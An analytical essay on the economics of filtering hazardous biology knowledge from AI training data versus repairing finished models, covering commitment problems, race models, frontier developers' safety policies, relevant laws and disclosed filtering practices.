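The example turns against filtering partly because its filter costs $20 million. That would pay for the large classifier priced earlier, but a keyword list and a small classifier would cost only about $0.3 million. Fifty people spending a month preparing the filter would add $1.4 million, at the median compensation of $330,000 a year used earlier. Filtering would then cost $1.7 million and save an expected $5 million, even though the developer could always repair the model.

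Developers can update the filter and reuse it for later models, which would further reduce the cost per model. Companies also have motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues point out that the people who run and work at these companies care about the effects of their products, and that this concern almost always favors more caution. They warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

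On these figures, a developer would filter even without the threat of a restart. But it would gain only $3.3 million, about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That gain would disappear if the filtered model lost that much profit by being slightly worse at biology. A developer cannot measure an effect that small in advance, so its decision depends more on its guess about how customers will respond than on the price of the filter.

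The calculation also assumes that a developer with a filtered model would not need the repair. Most developers will run classifiers anyway to catch requests about other hazards, and adding a subject to an existing classifier costs much less than building one. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends using several layers of defense, and a developer that does so pays for both measures. If filtering saved less than $17 million in repair costs per crossing, it would no longer cover its $1.7 million cost.

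### Why a promise to restart is hard to keep

A developer might try to give itself a reason to filter by promising to restart training if the model crosses the threshold. If it skips the filter anyway and the model crosses the threshold, a restart costs $5 billion and a repair costs $50 million. Breaking the promise therefore saves the developer $4.95 billion, minus whatever the lost trust is worth. The staff who choose the training data can work this out beforehand, so the promise does little to change their choice.

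Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and nobody would if they believed the government would never pay for flood protection. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the army engineers then put up dams and levees.

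Kydland and Prescott write that the outcome is "not due to myopia", since the government weighs the future correctly at every step. Its aims don't have to change either. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on their work explains that the constraints differ from one time to another. A developer has no model yet when it makes the promise, but when the time comes to keep the promise, it has a finished model that it could repair and sell.

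The flood plain example resembles a regulator's problem even more closely. A regulator could announce that any developer whose model crosses a threshold must restart. But it would be hard to order the restart once the model was finished and useful, and the company was offering to make it safer for 1 percent of the price. If several developers had skipped the filter, ordering all of them to restart would be harder still. A law against building on the flood plain solves the problem in that example, and the equivalent for AI is a rule that developers must filter before training. In the retraining example, obeying that rule costs $20 million, while carrying out the threat of a restart costs $5 billion.

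A purely profit-seeking developer would not want to make a binding promise in any case. Such a promise would lead it to filter, at an expected cost of $520 million, while staying free to repair the model would have an expected cost of $10 million. It would give up that freedom only for something worth at least $510 million, such as permission to train the model or matching promises from its rivals.

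### How this differs from the sunk-cost fallacy

The developer's reluctance to restart can look like the sunk-cost effect, which Arkes and Blumer (1985) describe in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* as a greater tendency to continue with something after investing money, effort or time in it. In their field study, theater customers who had paid more for a season subscription went to more plays over the next six months. Arkes and Blumer also found evidence that people behave this way because they don't want to appear wasteful.

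A developer that breaks its promise to restart isn't necessarily committing the sunk cost fallacy. It compares only future costs, $50 million to keep the old model against $5 billion to restart, and would make the same comparison if it had been given the model for free. Managers would be committing the fallacy if repair and the developer's share of the harm came to $6 billion, more than a restart, and they still kept the old model because they had spent $600 million on it.

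McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to take past spending into account because of what it reveals, its effect on reputation, or limits on money and time. A small developer that spent most of its funds on the first run may be unable to pay for another. Executives who scrap a model may also look incompetent to investors, who can see the write-off without seeing the danger that scrapping the model removed.

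### Making the promise believable

A promise to force a restart can influence a developer even if the developer doubts it will be kept. If the developer thinks there is a chance m that somebody will force it to restart, the expected cost of a crossing is m × R + (1 − m) × P. In the example, this passes the $200 million needed to justify filtering when m reaches about 3 percent. With a $1 billion restart, m would have to reach about 16 percent. A high restart cost can therefore still encourage filtering if developers take the threat at least slightly seriously.

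A developer can reduce the threat of a compulsory restart by not finding the hazard. It usually judges its own model, and admitting a hazard could cost it billions. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave a version of this problem as a reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher capability level could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. In the example, if developers admitted only one crossing in 25, compulsory restarts would make filtering worth just $20 million, the same as it costs.

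*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about promises between the United States and its adversaries, distinguishes two ways to make a promise credible. The first is to attach a penalty to breaking it. A developer could deposit money with an outside party and lose it by releasing a repaired model, but the deposit would have to exceed $4.95 billion to outweigh the saving. The second is to remove the tempting option. A developer could give an independent body control over whether its weights leave the testing environment. Like the regulator, that body would then need the resolve to refuse a repaired model that looked safe enough.

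### What race models imply about delay

Rivals make a restart harder to accept, and several economic models describe how. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

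When no team knows any team's capability, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, at

s = μ ÷ (e × n), or full safety if that is more than 1

The table gives the resulting probability of disaster with μ set to 1, calculated from their formulas.

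| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When every capability is public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity (how much losing first place matters to it), up to full safety. For example, a developer that cares greatly about staying first would not accept a six-month restart with a two-month lead, but might accept it with an eight-month lead.

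The model fits AI development only loosely, because its race has one winner and then ends, while commercial AI developers have kept overtaking one another and selling their products. Askell and colleagues note that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They doubt that being first is always an advantage, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If being first matters little, so does a delay, and developers face less pressure to cut safety. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers already penalize drug companies for unsafe products.

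Rivals can also slow each other down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

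Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, while Armstrong and colleagues find that more information increases the danger. The results differ because of when teams make their choices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only make it take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch and respond to each other, and secrecy lets a firm build a lead before its rival notices.

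This result gives only limited reason to expect restarts, because the firms in the model fear only a disaster that would end their own profits. A developer that bears 1 percent of the harm from a biological attack is closer to the low-risk case, where both firms race. Pausing also leaves a firm's capability unchanged in the model, while a developer that restarts has to give up the AI model it has built.

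A shared danger can weaken the case for stopping alone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the catastrophe hits every competitor no matter who causes it, so it cancels out when a firm compares moving first with waiting. Similarly, a developer that restarts would prevent little harm if a rival were already selling a model with the same hazardous knowledge. This argument is weaker for liability, because a developer can avoid liability by not releasing a dangerous model, even if a rival releases one.

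*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up AI development and raises the risk of catastrophe. In its main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if they race and 4.1 percent if they follow the common rule. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

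In that scenario, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by 0.083. If the same standard applied to each month of a four-month restart, the restart would have to cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 65 percent. Without the race, a cut to about 74 percent would be enough.

These numbers are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed how hard labs race rather than measuring it, setting the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The danger in the model is also loss of control over AI, which filtering may do little to prevent. The more useful result for restarts is that a rule binding everyone achieves much more than one company's restraint.

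Experiments with people suggest that companies that are behind would be the least willing to stop. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players representing companies choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, and nine on average. The unsafe choice always brings a larger reward in the current round, but each one raises the chance that the player loses everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants in a similar race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. Players in a short game are a poor substitute for a company's board, but the pattern is plausible, because a developer that is already trailing when it finds hazardous knowledge has the most to fear from another six months' delay.

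Filtering before training avoids most of this pressure. In the race models, safety slows a developer down. A restart would cause a long delay, but a developer can prepare a filter while it is still running the experiments that precede the main run. Askell and colleagues list low exposure, meaning a small loss if others fail to cooperate, among the conditions that help companies act responsibly together. A developer that filters while its rivals don't loses perhaps $20 million and some of its model's skill in biology, whereas one that restarts alone could lose billions of dollars and its place in the market.

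## What developers have promised and what they disclose about filtering

A developer that can repair a model cheaply has little financial reason to filter its training data first, unless a promise or a law would force it to retrain the model from scratch. Such a promise is most likely to appear in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

In the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic came fairly close to promising a restart if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. If temporary measures could not make the model safe enough to sell, Anthropic would withdraw it and offer one below the threshold. If those measures could not protect the model's weights from theft, Anthropic would delete the weights. It expected to need these steps only rarely.

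A developer that deletes a model's weights has to train again to get another model of that quality. But Anthropic promised deletion because of the risk of theft, not because of what the model had learned, so it could have trained the replacement on the same data once its security was good enough.

The old policy also had an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another company passed a threshold without equivalent ones and put the world at serious risk, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) overlooks this exception when it describes Anthropic's earlier commitments as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

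Anthropic revised the details several times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024, it decided that an AI able to copy itself and survive without human help should trigger more testing instead of stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the range of insiders those protections had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger in biology was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) was more likely than theft to cause this. Filtering would reduce that danger even when a jailbreak succeeds.

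### What changed in version 3

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the new version removed the company's commitment to pause. The paper quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

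Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is stronger against an open-ended pause than against a restart, because a company that retrains one model can keep selling its older ones and would have a new model after perhaps six months.

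The argument hardly applies to filtering before training, which delays a model very little. Anthropic could have promised to filter its data whatever its rivals did, but its plans to guard against chemical and biological weapons contain no such promise. They list classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, attempts by testers to break the safeguards, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security for the weights. Anthropic mentions training data only in its plans for AI that automates research, where it intends to look for data that conflicts with the values it has published for Claude.

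The recommendations for the industry set a goal but don't specify how to meet it. At the upper biological threshold, CB-2, a developer should be able to argue that even well-funded groups are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights. Filtering could support that argument because it is harder to undo than most unlearning, but a well-funded group could probably still retrain a filtered model. Anthropic expects developers would mainly need very strong security.

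Anthropic has also changed the CB-2 threshold. In February 2026, a model reached it if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since May, the model must give more help, enough to replace a scarce specialist, but the weapons need only be about as bad as COVID-19. A promise made in February to restart at CB-2 would therefore have meant something different by May. Anthropic says the new definition tracks the threat better.

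### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.4 has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, a term tied to Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or contributes to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

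| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Would hazardous biology knowledge alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | No |
| All competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good | No |
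| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Yes |

Under this appendix, a developer that found hazardous biology knowledge in an otherwise ordinary frontier model would therefore have no duty to delay. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it.

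The commitment to match a better safeguard could encourage filtering. Suppose a competitor showed that filtering made its models much safer. Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to filter the data for its next model, because it could do so at about the same cost. The commitment would not cover a model Anthropic had already trained, because matching the competitor would then mean restarting training at hundreds or thousands of times the cost.

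### Who could insist on a delay

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its board.

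That approval makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse. But the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it is a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Sharma advises that before boards approve a launch, they have their finance chief work out the effect of a 90-day delay, including which compute bills would continue and what the company owes its customers. Ninety days is about the low estimate for a restart, so a company that budgeted for it might still be unprepared for the middle estimate of six months.

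### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets the company reduce its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

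The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards. Halting leaves the trained weights intact, so OpenAI can continue from them later. The framework's examples of safeguards against malicious users are refusals, monitoring and restricted access, all of which a developer can apply to a finished model.

In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends some measures for all developers, because these measures do much less good if only one company adopts them. It also says that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

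Neither 2025 text appears to include retraining or deleting weights as a remedy for hazardous knowledge. Their competitor clauses could further weaken the case for retraining. Once a rival sells an equally dangerous model, OpenAI could argue that its own restraint would do less good, although it would still have to do better than that rival. A promise to filter would not need such an exception, because filtering costs so little.

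### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may discover a model's capabilities only after release and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. "Retrain" could mean anything from a few days of refusal training to a new pretraining run. Companies also list unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that Anthropic is planning for a new pretraining run.

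Anthropic also tells investors that its safety work could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This matters because more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, the same article reports. At that share, such models would account for over $9 billion of its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion.

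A six-month restart would put only part of that money at risk, because Anthropic could have kept selling its older models and updating its existing base model. But the figure shows that customers move quickly to new models, which makes a delay more expensive.

Anthropic tells investors that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgment call, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Synthetic data could likewise pass on hazardous knowledge.

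Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Even if a developer were insured, its ability to pay would therefore still limit how much of the harm it paid for.

### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, a month before the filing, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting outside evaluators. Altman agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

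thezvi reads the prospectus the same way: Anthropic will accept the evaluators but will not slow down alone. He adds that its central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company that believes this would expect a long delay to cost it much more than a few quarters of sales.

Anthropic nevertheless postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. It will sometimes accept a delay it would not promise in advance, at least when the delay is short and it does not have to discard a model.

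Outside evaluators could matter more for filtering than the calls for a slower pace. With good access, they would make it harder for a developer to avoid an expensive remedy by not finding the hazard. They could also check what a filter removed without the developer having to publish its list of dangerous topics.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law lets them choose their own safeguards, so a company can comply without filtering its training data. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The New Republic. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline when it takes full effect at the start of 2027.

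SB 53 makes a published promise enforceable, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a developer that had promised to restart training would save $4.95 billion by repairing the model instead. The fine would hardly affect that choice, though a public finding that the company had broken its promise might.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified it and why. A brief, general statement could satisfy this requirement without revealing how well a filter works.

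The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's voluntary code of practice lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that had to withdraw a model might retrain it or offer a repaired version instead.

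American regulators have forced companies to destroy trained models, though because of how the companies obtained their data. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Those models also cost far less than a frontier model.

None of these laws requires a developer to filter out hazardous knowledge or to restart training when it finds some. Even a few percent chance of a compulsory restart could make filtering worthwhile, but there is currently little legal basis for compelling one.

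### Who says they filter

In 2022, OpenAI gave the clearest reason for filtering data before training, when it explained how it had removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator, DALL·E 2. It preferred to remove too much, because it could teach the model more later but would find it much harder to make the model forget what it had learned. The filters also removed more images of women than of men, so OpenAI reweighted the remaining data to correct this.

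OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards among the subjects the company filtered from the training data. In 2025, OpenAI reused those filters for gpt-oss, its open-weight language models. The two cards name the subjects but do not give enough detail for outsiders to judge how much hazardous text remained.

OpenAI also tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if other people trained it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold. This result is little evidence about the filter's effect, because they had no unfiltered copy of gpt-oss for comparison.

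Other large developers have disclosed less about filtering hazardous knowledge. Anthropic described its filtering experiment in detail, but its system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions only general data cleaning and filtering. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 lists safety filtering without naming the subjects filtered. For Llama 3, Meta removed websites ranked as harmful under its safety standards, along with adult sites and sites containing a lot of personal information. Any of these companies may filter more than it reports, and filtering may differ for later models.

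Developers of biology models have been more specific. The Arc Institute excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, from the training data for its DNA model Evo 2, then checked that the model performed poorly on those viruses. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences, and entries for agents and toxins that the US government lists as dangerous, before it trained the open version of its protein model ESM3.

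Fine-tuning can restore some of the abilities these filters are meant to remove. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting viruses it had not seen. It could also pick out variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, though not much better than chance.

### Does cheap repair explain the record?

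The safety policies mainly cover what a developer does to a finished model. None commits a developer to retraining from scratch on filtered data, which costs far more. This is consistent with the view that developers have less reason to filter training data when they can fix a finished model cheaply.

The biology models also fit this pattern, because their developers published the weights and so had less use for repairing the models afterward. Filtering was also unusually easy for these developers because databases label genomes and proteins by organism, so they could exclude a group of viruses without training a classifier to recognize dangerous text.

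GPT-4o is harder to explain this way. OpenAI kept the model's weights private and could have relied on refusals and classifiers, but it also filtered the training data. One possible reason is that filtering is cheap. Another, suggested by OpenAI's explanation for DALL·E 2, is that it worried it could not make a model forget something, however much it spent.

Open weights do not always lead to filtering either. Meta released Llama 2 with open weights in 2023 and wrote that it had deliberately avoided further filtering of the training data. It wanted the model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and feared that removing too much text could erase some groups of people from the data. Meta was discussing offensive text, not weapons, but a developer could make the same argument about biology. The decision would then depend on the value of the lost knowledge, not the cost of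 retraining.
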